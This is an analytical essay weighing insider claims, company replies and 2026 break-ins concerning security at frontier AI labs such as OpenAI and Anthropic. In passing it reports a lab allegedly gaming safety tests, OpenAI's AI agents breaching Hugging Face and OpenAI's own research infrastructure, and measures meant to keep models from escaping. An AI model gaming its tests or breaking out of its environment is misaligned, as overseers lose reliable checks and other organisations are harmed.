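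The report became public on 11 March 2024. In *Defense in Depth* (2024), Harris, Harris and Beall write that they worked on it for thirteen months and spoke to more than 200 people. These included American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies, AI safety organisations, security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier developers. Only some of these people were therefore insiders. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, reported that the authors had spoken to staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, but nobody has published how many they spoke to at any of the four.

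The authors started with people they knew. Jeremie told GZERO that they had already spoken to many of the field's main contributors, and that they tried to reach every group with informed opinions, including company leaders and people sceptical of AI risk. They talked to executives, policy staff, safety researchers and the people who make models more capable at the companies. During a tour of one laboratory, a researcher took Jeremie aside and, unprompted, asked him to recommend that the government nationalise frontier AI research.

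The authors don't explain in their executive summary whether they taped the conversations, took notes or asked everyone the same questions, and the Harrises didn't explain this in their press interviews. The authors quote people directly, so they must have kept some notes or messages. One long quotation in their 2025 follow-up contains the abbreviation "tbc", for "to be clear", so that person probably answered in writing.

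Gladstone told The Washington Times (2024) that it would not link problems to particular companies because it wanted to protect its sources. This is sensible, since a manager who knew which company an account came from could probably guess which employee had given it. Jeremie told Perrigo that many insiders also kept quiet because they expected to lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. They hoped to change their companies from inside, so they might have stayed quiet even with strong legal protection.

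Leaving out the companies' names makes the claims harder to test. No company can deny an accusation against an unnamed laboratory, and even readers who accept the claims can't tell whether the problem is at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic.

### What the employees feared

Most of the complaints that Perrigo describes are about what a model might do and how its developer would respond, not about theft. One person said their laboratory was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another feared their laboratory couldn't contain an AGI, even though the laboratory thought one might arrive soon. A third, with direct knowledge of one laboratory, believed it was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass them.

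Many technical staff privately thought that many developers' defences were "inadequate to resist a sustained IP exfiltration campaign by a sophisticated attacker", meaning the theft of intellectual property such as model weights or algorithmic secrets. The authors themselves predict that, without direct government help for developers, attempts to steal models would probably succeed, if they hadn't already.

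The staff were almost certainly right, but honest engineers at a well-run developer would have said the same, since RAND's researchers doubt that any company can reliably keep out the most capable states. The finding is more useful as evidence against complacency. If a company was assuring customers or investors that its secrets were safe, many of the people who knew its systems apparently disagreed.

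### Coffee shops and the missing Chinese model

The Harrises gave The Washington Times more specific accounts in June 2024. Jeremie said that employees took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. Gladstone had also learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. The newspaper combined these accounts, describing researchers playing with powerful models outside a secure environment.

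Jeremie's words don't quite establish that. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, so nobody was running one on a laptop in a café. A researcher there would have been testing a small model or connecting to the company's servers. A stranger could still read the screen or snatch the laptop while it was unlocked, and a foreign intelligence service could easily learn which café the researchers like, but this would mainly put code, documents and login sessions at risk. How serious the risk is depends on what the laptop could access, which Jeremie didn't say.

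Edouard said an insider had told him about a conversation in which an AI worker asked a laboratory's security official about Chinese theft. The official wasn't concerned, because no model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared in China. Jeremie summarised this thinking as a belief that nothing could have been stolen unless a Chinese model of equal quality was on the public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores.

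The official wrongly assumed that a thief would show off what he had taken. An intelligence service that copied a model would have good reasons to hide it, since publishing it might reveal the theft and cut off the service's access. It could use the model privately or study it for weaknesses. A thief who took algorithmic secrets would have nothing to show until he had used them to train a model, which could take months. Some thefts, such as copying users' conversations or an executive's travel plans, don't help anyone build a model.

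Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of seeing no equal Chinese model is 80 per cent if a theft has taken place and 95 per cent if it hasn't. Someone who put the chance of a theft at 50 per cent, and then saw no such model, should lower that estimate only to about 46 per cent. The official treated the absence of such a model as close to proof that no theft had taken place. His reasoning would be better if he had been thinking only of a commercial thief, who would want to sell the stolen model.

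A strong Chinese model is also not proof of theft, because good Chinese researchers can evidently find ways to use computing power more efficiently themselves. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, combined three new techniques in a model released in December 2024. The Harrises later wrote that these techniques had made DeepSeek's use of computing power more than ten times as efficient, and that American laboratories develop the same kinds of advantages internally.

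Edouard also heard the story secondhand at best, and the official may have had better reasons that were lost in the retelling. Such officials may not be typical today, either. In November 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI companies were recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies.

Edouard also said that American AI work "is just being stolen on a routine basis". The newspaper's article gives no example of such theft, but it does report that Google DeepMind told members of the House of Representatives in 2023 that it was rethinking what it published because of how China might use it. Edouard came closest to comparing companies when he said that security was "far lower" at smaller laboratories than at giants such as Google and Microsoft. This is consistent with Aschenbrenner's guess that Google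 probably had the best security of any AI developer.

### What the method can support

The Harrises had contacts rather than a sampling frame, which is a list of everyone they could have asked. Survey researchers usually choose people from such a list by a fixed rule and report how many answered, which lets them estimate how common an opinion is. Jeremie told Perrigo that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers" who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. Worried people would be more likely than contented ones to come to such a project, so the Harrises would hear a lot of worry even if most employees were calm.

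Gladstone looked for sceptics and executives to interview, which should have reduced the bias. But it published no count of who said what, so "many of their own technical staff" is as vague as the "some staff" in Reuters' report. Jeremie argued that the people who follow the risks most closely, and often know the most, tend to be the most concerned. That may be true of security engineers, who see the failures, but we would expect the same pattern if worried people chose to study the risks in the first place.

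Like the anonymous press reports, the interviews are better evidence that a practice or opinion existed than of how common it was. Interviewers can also ask how a speaker knows something, and can hear things no survey would ask about, such as the official's odd reasoning. But others can follow up only if the interviewers publish enough detail, and Gladstone's promise of secrecy about companies prevented that.

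The authors are also advocates. They recommended a new federal agency to license advanced AI, with criminal penalties for some conduct, and Gladstone AI later produced a policy guide for Congress that called for better practices "radically and urgently". The firm makes its money advising the government about AI, so alarming findings are good for business. The Harrises seem sincere, since they began working on AI and national security in 2020, well before the contract. Still, people sure of a danger may choose the most alarming quotations and summarise them generously.

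The State Department did not adopt the findings. According to the title page, the authors' views are their own, and the department told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult. Such disclaimers are routine on commissioned work and don't mean that officials doubted the report. But without the department's endorsement, the newspaper's phrase "government-backed researchers" gives the claims little extra authority.

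Gladstone's main answer to such doubts is that others challenged its work. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that government specialists, including experts on weapons of mass destruction, had attacked the analysis and recommendations in workshops. Harris and colleagues also concede that some recommendations may be flawed and that experts should vet them. This is a decent check on the policies but a poor one on the insiders' claims, because a weapons expert can't tell whether an unnamed engineer has described her employer's servers correctly.

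The follow-up answers the suspicion of bias more directly. The Harrises asked twelve current or former researchers about the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI, and saw no noticeable difference between the answers of those with a financial interest in the companies and those without one. The question concerned a different danger, and twelve people are too few to reveal a modest difference. The follow-up does show that the Harrises could publish a count when they wanted to.

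### The 2025 follow-up

In April 2025 the brothers published a second report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). It drew on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with specialists, including former special forces soldiers, data centre builders and staff of AI companies. The published version was redacted, but the brothers told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that an unredacted one had circulated in the Trump White House.

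The section on data centres contains better evidence than the 2024 report because it includes the authors' own observations. In November 2024 they visited a data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom thought that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The centre's security lead said that recovery would take at least six months, perhaps a year. The authors valued the facility at $2 billion. They also watched a demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it. Redactions hide the method of the $20,000 strike, so outside experts can't check whether it would work. The strike would also be sabotage, and wouldn't give anyone the model.

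For the developers' own security the Harrises went back to unnamed people:

| Claim | Whose word it rests on | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| State attackers regularly stole leading models' weights | "Lab insiders", no number | Presented as fact; the insiders' basis is unknown |
| The Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer | One former defence official, and the authors' own judgment | Inference |
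| China obtained unpublished Google research, and many students there could read it | One former senior intelligence official | Report of non-public cases |
| Two flaws at OpenAI together let staff reach and remove the weights of its most valuable model | One former OpenAI researcher | Observed fact, at least partly secondhand |
| OpenAI's leaders accept weak security because they expect no serious punishment | One former OpenAI researcher, who calls it a guess | Motive |
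| Security improved somewhat over the previous year | Several researchers | Judgment |
| Outsiders were getting updates on confidential training runs in 2020 | The authors, who received them | Observed fact |

The Harrises can vouch best for the last claim. They were independent researchers at the time, with no right to the information, but friends in the industry gave it to them. That is firsthand evidence that algorithmic secrets leaked through conversation, though the Harrises don't report how detailed the updates were.

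The claim that model weights are regularly stolen is the most serious and one of the weakest. The Harris brothers say insiders made it during the first study. Yet the passage of the 2024 report that Perrigo quotes says only that thefts would probably succeed and might already have happened, which is oddly cautious if insiders had described regular thefts. The sources may have asked for discretion, or the claim may have been exaggerated in retelling. In a footnote, the brothers say that later events justified the insiders' concerns. They cite a phishing campaign against OpenAI's staff, the Google engineer's thefts, and the theft of a Microsoft key that opened customers' cloud data, but none of these was a theft of a frontier model's weights.

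The claim about Chinese penetration appears in the executive summary without a source. Its support comes thirty pages later from a former defence official, who added that legislators would push much harder for controls if they understood how far foreign nationals might have compromised the companies. Earlier in the report, a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, says almost the same thing about legislators. The two are probably the same man. Numbering the interviewees would have let readers check this without identifying anyone.

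The account of the two flaws is much more useful. One let people grant access to the weights. Red teamers, who attack a company's systems on its behalf to find weak points, discovered the other. The researcher thought it would have let any employee take the weights off the servers undetected. He said security staff and management knew about both flaws and left them unfixed for months, and he didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since. The company had logged the second flaw in its documentation and on Slack, so a dated record should exist.

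William Saunders told the Senate something similar in 2024, but he left open whether an alarm would have stopped a thief. The second flaw the researcher described would answer that question. The researcher might be Saunders, a colleague who had heard about the same problem, or someone from a different period, and the Harrises give no dates. His account therefore adds detail to the testimony but may not come from a second witness. OpenAI told Perrigo that it wasn't entirely clear what the claims referred to but that they appeared outdated.

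The Harrises had written that most executives underestimate foreign spies. The researcher who spoke about motive disagreed. He thought that OpenAI's leaders fully understood the threat and had calculated that falling behind in the race would hurt them more than bad security. To his credit, he added that this was "just my guess" and that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. The Harrises printed his objection although it contradicted their own explanation, which counts in favour of their honesty.

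Later writers have been less careful about the uncertainty. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) states that Gladstone "documents significant vulnerabilities at every level of model development". For most of the claims about developers, Gladstone documents only that someone described a vulnerability, and repeating those claims in another publication adds no evidence.

### The joke about the leading Chinese AI lab

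In the follow-up, Harris and Harris also write that a researcher told them of a running joke at the researcher's lab that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because spies were probably seeing everything. The joke resembles the title of Aschenbrenner's memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

The assessment identifies neither the researcher nor the laboratory, and it doesn't describe the person as a former employee. This is therefore not necessarily a second OpenAI employee confirming the memo, even though the next paragraph is about Aschenbrenner's dismissal. The assessment's authors heard the joke between 2022 and early 2024, and Aschenbrenner wrote the memo in 2023. If the researcher worked at OpenAI, the joke may have come from the memo's title, or Aschenbrenner may have taken the title from a joke his colleagues were already telling. He could even have been the researcher. If the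 researcher worked elsewhere, the joke could have spread between companies whose staff know one another socially.

The two accounts can't be counted as independent sources on this evidence. Gladstone could settle part of the question by saying whether the laboratory was OpenAI and when it heard the joke, though identifying the laboratory might expose the source. Even if the joke arose separately at another company, it would show only that employees there also expected spies, which they could do without having seen any.

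### How RAND used its experts

RAND's earlier report on protecting model weights also relied on interviews with unnamed experts, but its researchers asked them a different kind of question, about how an attacker could steal weights and what would prevent it. The report lists 38 distinct routes and gives real cases of attackers using many of them. A security engineer can dispute any of these routes without knowing the interviewees, so the report depends much less on who they were. The later RAND study of algorithmic secrets also states how many specialists it consulted, and IAPS reports 21 for its own study of data centres.

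The Harrises use RAND's five-level scale but criticise its report on model weights for leaving out sabotage and training runs spread over several sites. The sabotage criticism is fair if the aim is to protect a national project, though RAND set out only to study theft. Gladstone tried to find out how the developers actually behave, which RAND didn't attempt. Only insiders could tell it that, so it needed to be more open than RAND about how many insiders it had interviewed and how each of them knew what they reported.

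## How companies answer, and what their answers concede

Gladstone's 2024 report named no companies, so none had to answer it. Newspapers and outside hackers named OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies replied. A company knows its own systems better than its critics do and has no reason to invent a weakness, so readers can usually believe what it admits. Its denials deserve less trust, but a flat denial of a specific claim is still some evidence, because a former employee or a leaked document could show it was false.

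### Reading a reply sentence by sentence

A reader can ask four questions about each sentence of a reply:

1. What does the company deny?
2. What does it concede, either by saying so or by taking it for granted?
3. Which part of the accusation does it leave unanswered?
4. Could anyone check the sentence, and against what record?

NDTV reports that OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work. In saying so, OpenAI concedes that more people used to have access and denies nothing about the past. It does not say when it made the change or how many people lost access, but its permission records from before and after would show both.

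Newspapers often paraphrase companies' answers, which matters when a concession depends on a single word. Reuters reported that OpenAI "now" reviews its internal tools regularly, suggesting that it once did not, but the word may be the reporters' own. They probably chose it carefully, since a spokesperson who had said that the reviews always took place would have asked for a correction. Even so, a direct quotation is stronger evidence of a concession.

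The replies below come from The Star, DT Next and NDTV.

| OpenAI's reply | What it denies | What it concedes | What it leaves unanswered | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It disagrees with "many of the claims" Aschenbrenner has made since leaving (Liz Bourgeois, 2024) | Some unnamed claims | Some of his claims may be right | Which claims are wrong | Nothing, until it names one |
| It started investing in security "years before ChatGPT" (Matt Knight, 2024) | That it neglected security | Nothing | How much it invested, and whether that was enough | Budgets and staff numbers |
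| The 2023 intruder accessed only company-wide Slack channels (2026) | Access to restricted channels | The intrusion | What employees had written in the open channels | Slack logs and the investigators' report |
| Much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores, and the monorepo lacks critical model details such as the weights (2026) | That access to the monorepo opens everything | Some of the most sensitive work is outside those stores | What counts as critical, and when it created the stores | Permission settings and creation dates |
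| It now reviews internal tools regularly (2026) | That reviews are irregular today | They were probably irregular before | When the change came | Dated review records |
| It took immediate action on flaws that outside researchers reported (Drew Pusateri, 2026) | Delay | The flaws | What counts as action | Dates of each report and repair |
| It recognises "a need to move faster" (Pusateri, 2026) | Nothing | Its security practices have to change more quickly | Which practices are behind | Nothing |
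| Its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job" (Elana Widmann, 2026) | That management failed to act | There were risks to find | What happened to the earlier warnings | Records of who found each risk, and when |

Bourgeois disputed only what Aschenbrenner had said since leaving, not his memo. In the same newspaper report, Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said of hiring talented people from abroad, "It comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out." He was therefore conceding in 2024 that the company had not yet solved a problem closely related to the subject of the memo.

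Pusateri's claim about immediate action is the easiest to test, and it looks at least partly wrong. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, told The New York Times that his team's report on a ChatGPT flaw stalled in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. He said it reached the right engineers only after he wrote to friends at the company and to Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer. Wardle also said that these people were responsive, and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the end of the month in which he reported it. Pusateri may have been counting from when the engineers heard about it.

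His remark about moving faster is a real but mild concession. He tied it to the growing abilities of frontier models, so he could have meant that the threat had grown, not that OpenAI had been slow before. Employees who complained about security in 2022 or 2023 can't claim it as an admission that they were right at the time.

### Four kinds of answer

OpenAI narrows an accusation when it says that the monorepo has no weights or that the intruder stayed out of restricted channels. Such answers are the most useful kind because they are specific enough to be proved false. But the company can deny a claim that its critics never made. For example, Reuters does not report that any of its five sources said the monorepo held the weights.

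A company that responds by reporting a later fix usually supports the critic's account. Reuters' sources described what OpenAI had done in the past, and the company answered in the present tense, so both can be right. A company may also be wrong that a fix is complete. In *The defender's window is closing*, an account of a recent campaign to repair its own systems, OpenAI writes that follow-up checks found corrected code that had been merged into the shared codebase but was not yet running on all the machines that needed it.

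General descriptions of a company's security programme are the least informative answers. Asked about employees' view that management had not acted on their concerns, Widmann said that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it was still investing in network isolation, monitoring, patching and access controls. Nearly every large technology company could truthfully say the same. OpenAI also wrote this way before the troubles of 2026. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced a "forward-looking commitment to security excellence" and reported that the company had funded 28 outside research projects on cybersecurity.

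Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made something like a confession in *The Defender’s Window*, an essay on his personal blog, when he wrote that the "tech debt of every company masks significant flaws". Tech debt is the accumulation of shortcuts in old code. The statement covers OpenAI, but it applies equally to all of its rivals, so the admission does OpenAI almost no harm. He was more specific about the attack on Hugging Face, writing that the agents had also penetrated OpenAI's own research infrastructure. This fits the complaint of three of Reuters' sources about untested changes to sandboxes, although Brockman blamed previously unknown flaws and leaked passwords.

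Finally, a company can criticise its accuser. When Hacktron's researchers reported in July that they had broken in, Stuckey wrote to them on Slack that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, according to messages the Times saw. He later apologised, and OpenAI publicly thanked the researchers. An accuser's motive or conduct matters a great deal when readers have only her word, but much less once the company has confirmed the flaw.

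### Anthropic's answer to Cathedral

Anthropic used three of the four kinds of answer in October 2026, after Cathedral Systems announced it had got into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other firms' business software. Cathedral said its AI agents had found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. Anthropic denied that Cathedral had reached Claude users' conversations, source code or model weights. These denials are strong because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a false statement about the theft of its most valuable property could have led to lawsuits from investors.

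But none of the press accounts reports Anthropic denying that Cathedral could read the Slack messages. According to the Russian business site Inc. Russia, staff had discussed the company's most advanced models in them, so an intruder could have learned algorithmic secrets without access to the source code. Anthropic may have counted Slack among the "IT systems" it admitted to, in which case "limited" describes the number of systems, not the value of what was in them.

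Anthropic also said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and had broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral replied in its report that it had kept its access to the data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. If Anthropic is right about the undisclosed activity, Cathedral behaved badly, since a company can't easily close a path that nobody has told it about. The accusation also makes Anthropic's other assurances a little harder to accept, because Cathedral's researchers may have reached more than they reported. Anthropic would need complete logs to rule that out.

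Companies' answers may be incomplete. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that its alarms had picked up "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off the access the same day. By writing "some", Anthropic concedes that its alarms missed the rest, though it could have found the rest in its logs afterwards. The "same day" could be the day of the first alarm, which would be an impressive response, or the day of Cathedral's report, which would mean that the intruders kept their access for a while after the alarm. Anthropic could settle this by publishing both dates.

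Anthropic's account of the repair is better than most. The company switched off the affected services and, according to Inc. Russia, restored them only after the vendors confirmed that the holes were closed. It found no sign that anyone else had used the holes. It also informed federal officials, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, whereas OpenAI told no law enforcement agency about the 2023 intrusion. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security told TechRadar that Anthropic deserved credit for its response but that independent verification that the attack paths were closed mattered more. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic handled outside software and that the company could have done better.

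Cathedral had reasons to play up the break-in. It sells security services and had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's earlier quarrel with Anthropic. These interests are a good reason to discount how Cathedral characterized the break-in, but Anthropic's admissions independently establish the core of the story.

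### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI's actions are better evidence of how it views its own security than its spokespeople's statements, though some of those actions are better documented than others. The most striking is that it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, according to one of Reuters' sources. NDTV's text includes no comment from OpenAI on the move. Nobody has published how many production engineers OpenAI had, so a quarter might be ten people or a hundred, and nobody has reported how long they stayed in security work.

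OpenAI also announced that month that it had paused certain frontier workloads that could run code or reach the internet, brought in stricter isolation and continuous security testing, and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had temporarily slowed down to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security.

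These steps support Pusateri's statement in September that OpenAI had slowed some development. They also differ from the executives' earlier answer to the two worried employees, which put the release schedule first. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, said training runs would now have to meet the new requirements before going ahead, and staff would have to wait for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company by then, and OpenAI's reaction to a scandal is poor evidence of how it weighs a warning from its own staff.

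Nearly all the August measures were meant to stop models from escaping. Some, such as cutting research machines off from the internet, would also hinder a spy, but none reduces the number of employees who can read the monorepo.

The repair campaign came closer to addressing the employees' complaints. OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and put more than 250 people to work on more than 100 service areas, using its own models to look for flaws. It closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. That speed is creditable, but it suggests that some of the issues were already known and fairly easy to fix, since OpenAI says it had gathered existing findings into a shared backlog. Every large company has such a backlog. The age of the 53 issues would show whether OpenAI acted too slowly, as the employees said, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

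OpenAI also admitted that it began by mapping its own systems, and that the early search for whoever was responsible for a flaw "still depended on people finding the right team". So it had no complete, usable list of its systems and their owners when it started, which is among the first things a security team needs. Its agents reproduced 19.5 per cent of the findings in a running system and identified 37 per cent as duplicates, but OpenAI doesn't give the total, so the confirmed flaws could number a few dozen or many thousands.

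OpenAI's account also promotes its products, and ends by inviting readers to apply for its security models and telling customers to talk to their account team. A firm that sells tools for finding flaws gains by showing that they found many, so these admissions partly serve its interest. OpenAI's admission of a gap between merged and deployed fixes is more believable, because the gap makes its methods look less effective.

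On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced its next security sprint and larger bug bounties. It chose Cathedral as its partner for the sprint, a week after Anthropic had accused the firm of breaking its rules, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. OpenAI may have enjoyed choosing a firm that its competitor had accused, but it is unlikely to have let Cathedral examine its systems if it had thought the firm incompetent. Reuters had asked OpenAI for comment before the announcement and published its story the day after. Its questions may have affected the timing, although OpenAI probably needed longer than that to agree terms with an outside firm and redesign its rewards.

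The midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The top base award, for exceptional findings, stayed at $100,000. The widely reported $172,000 is what that award could reach with every bonus. According to Clubic, OpenAI offered the figure as an illustration and has not paid it to anyone.

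In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500, exactly what Hacktron received, to $51,577. Hacktron probably won't get the difference, because OpenAI promised to top up awards from the 30 days before the announcement, a period that began about 3 October, and the Times reported Hacktron's award on 29 September. The $500 that OpenAI paid Wardle's group falls outside the window for the same reason.

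Higher rewards address Wardle's complaint about money but not his complaint that the report sat unread. Fixing that depends on how many people read the reports and how quickly. Higher rewards also don't change what OpenAI's own employees can access.

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had significantly restructured its internal research systems since July and that its new requirements slow the pace of releases. It also wrote that it "now" monitors frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, including every internal setting where models use tools. By writing "now" and "most", OpenAI concedes that its monitoring used to cover less and still has gaps. The two employees had complained about monitoring during tests, a different stage, so this concession supports their general worry but doesn't prove their particular claim.

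### The companies' side of it

Some of the vagueness in these replies is reasonable. A company that names its separate stores and describes the controls on them gives an attacker a list of targets, and one that explains a flaw before fixing it makes it easier for others to exploit. OpenAI applies the same caution to other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company reports flaws privately at first and usually makes them public only with the maintainer's consent. Anthropic likewise had to consider the vendors' other customers, who used the same faulty programs.

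The companies may also be right about how much is exposed. An employee with broad access may not know what she can't open, and losing the weights would be much worse than losing research notes. OpenAI's claim that the weights are not in the monorepo is important for readers to know, even if it doesn't answer the complaint.

Widmann is also partly right that fixing problems shows a programme at work. Good security teams find flaws constantly, and a company that never announced any would be more worrying. But the argument works best for flaws the programme found itself. OpenAI can fairly take credit for finding the recording device in its conference room. Hacktron and Wardle's group found other flaws from outside, and the Hugging Face attack exposed weaknesses that OpenAI's own agents had exploited. Employees say they had warned about some of the other problems years before.

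The need for secrecy doesn't explain why the companies leave out dates. OpenAI could say what month it created the separate stores, when it began regularly reviewing its tools, and how long the 53 urgent issues had been open. None of this would help a thief get in. If the separate stores existed in 2022, the employees' complaint about the monorepo was much less serious than it sounded, and OpenAI would have good reason to say so.

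## Break-ins and arrests that tested the claims

OpenAI and Anthropic each admitted in 2026 that outside researchers had got into their systems. A jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets that January, and federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October. Each event is evidence for or against some of the insiders' claims, but only those about the same company, kind of secret and period.

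### Hacktron at OpenAI

Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI started looking for a way into OpenAI on 23 July 2026, according to Mint's *Indian-origin researchers used Claude AI to hack OpenAI's systems*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. They began with a flaw in the outside software behind OpenAI's public help forum. A weakness in OpenAI's own login system then let them take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, through which they reached the monorepo. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this took under 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

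The researchers used an employee's account to propose a harmless change to a documentation file, then stopped. OpenAI didn't accept the change. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the monorepo contains important software and algorithmic material, but probably not the model weights. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three researchers, told The New York Times that the same hack could have let him read the staff's Slack messages.

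A few employees' accounts were enough to open the monorepo, which supports the claim of Reuters' five sources that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects. The researchers stopped early, so they didn't establish how much of the monorepo those accounts could read, or whether an alarm would have interrupted someone copying it in bulk. None of the reports mentions OpenAI noticing the researchers before they reported themselves.

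The five also said that outsiders could get sensitive information with relative ease. Hacktron spent three days and $3,000, less than the several weeks and $10,000 that RAND's researchers allow for a single capable hacker, although the $3,000 leaves out the pay of three experienced specialists. Hacktron's first attempts failed, using a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that is available only to qualified security professionals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day it had produced a working attack. The break-in was therefore easy partly because of a tool that wasn't available when Hacktron started. A foreign intelligence service could have used more people instead in 2023, but Hacktron's three days don't show that it would have got in.

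The permissions on an employee's account in July 2026 are better evidence of OpenAI's past security than the break-in itself. OpenAI and one of the five sources agree that the company has restricted access to sensitive work since 2023. If so, an employee's account probably gave access to at least as much in 2023 as it did in July 2026.

By Hacktron's account, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. It paid the researchers $6,500 on 1 September and said the award was for the finding on its own side, not for what they had done to the forum software, which its bug bounty didn't cover. Mint says the three were working under the programme's legal protection for outside testers. The disagreement may help explain why OpenAI's security chief was at first annoyed with them, but it doesn't affect what they found.

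Two months earlier, in May 2026, a malware campaign had infected two OpenAI employees' devices, and the company saw unauthorised access to a limited number of the code repositories they could open. It said the attackers had taken some login credentials but no user data or intellectual property. This counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, because two infected machines exposed only a few repositories. But the summary in The Hacker News doesn't name those repositories, so the monorepo could have been among them, and the attackers, who used malware that collects credentials, may not have been looking for research at all.

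### Objective-See's slow report

In September 2026, the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that would have exposed a ChatGPT user's entire private chat history and let an attacker interact unseen with the user's browser sessions. According to DT Next, the attacker needed to have compromised the user's device already. That makes the flaw less serious, since someone who controls a laptop can usually read a good deal anyway. The flaw gave no access to OpenAI's own systems.

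The case is more useful for testing two employees' complaint to the Times that OpenAI dismissed warnings or acted on them too slowly. Patrick Wardle of Objective-See has independent evidence, because his own report stalled. OpenAI fixed the flaw after he contacted people he knew there, and he thought the $500 it paid his group was low for such a severe flaw.

OpenAI fixed the problem in Hacktron's report within hours. That report was more urgent, and the researchers were already talking to Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, in a shared Slack channel. OpenAI also acted on Wardle's report once Stuckey knew about it. The company could evidently act quickly when an outside warning reached the right person. That doesn't address the two employees' complaint, though, because they had e-mailed their warning directly to executives.

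### Cathedral at Anthropic

Cathedral Systems' AI agents needed less than 12 hours to reach Anthropic's staff records and Slack messages, but the whole effort took longer. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, gave up, and then turned to business programs that Anthropic buys from other companies. TechRadar's account, which could also be true, is that Cathedral's human researchers failed for a few days and then handed the job to the agents.

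Cathedral told Anthropic about the break-in in early October, and The Washington Post reported it on 26 October. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had got into some of its sales, personnel and IT systems, though not its source code or model weights.

Anthropic may be right that the firm hid part of its activity, because Anthropic's own systems had logged at least some of what the agents did. Its claim that Cathedral exaggerated the threat to national security is harder to accept, because the threat depends on what staff had written on Slack, which neither side has described.

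Cathedral had a lot to gain from alarming people. It was only months old but had raised $160 million, and investors valued it at $1.4 billion. Inc. Russia reports that Gavin Kliger, a co-founder, had taken part in Pentagon discussions about what would happen if a foreign state got hold of a leading AI laboratory's research. Cathedral's report then circulated among government departments, and an unnamed senior official told the Post that if a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. The official was inferring this from Cathedral's result, so the remark isn't separate evidence of what China can do.

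A week after the Post's story, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. Kliger, by then described as chief executive, said that OpenAI was "setting an important example", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. Cathedral now has a commercial reason to speak well of OpenAI and little reason to correct anything it overstated about Anthropic, so its opinions are no use for comparing the two companies. The partnership gives less reason to doubt the break-in itself, which Anthropic had confirmed before OpenAI's announcement.

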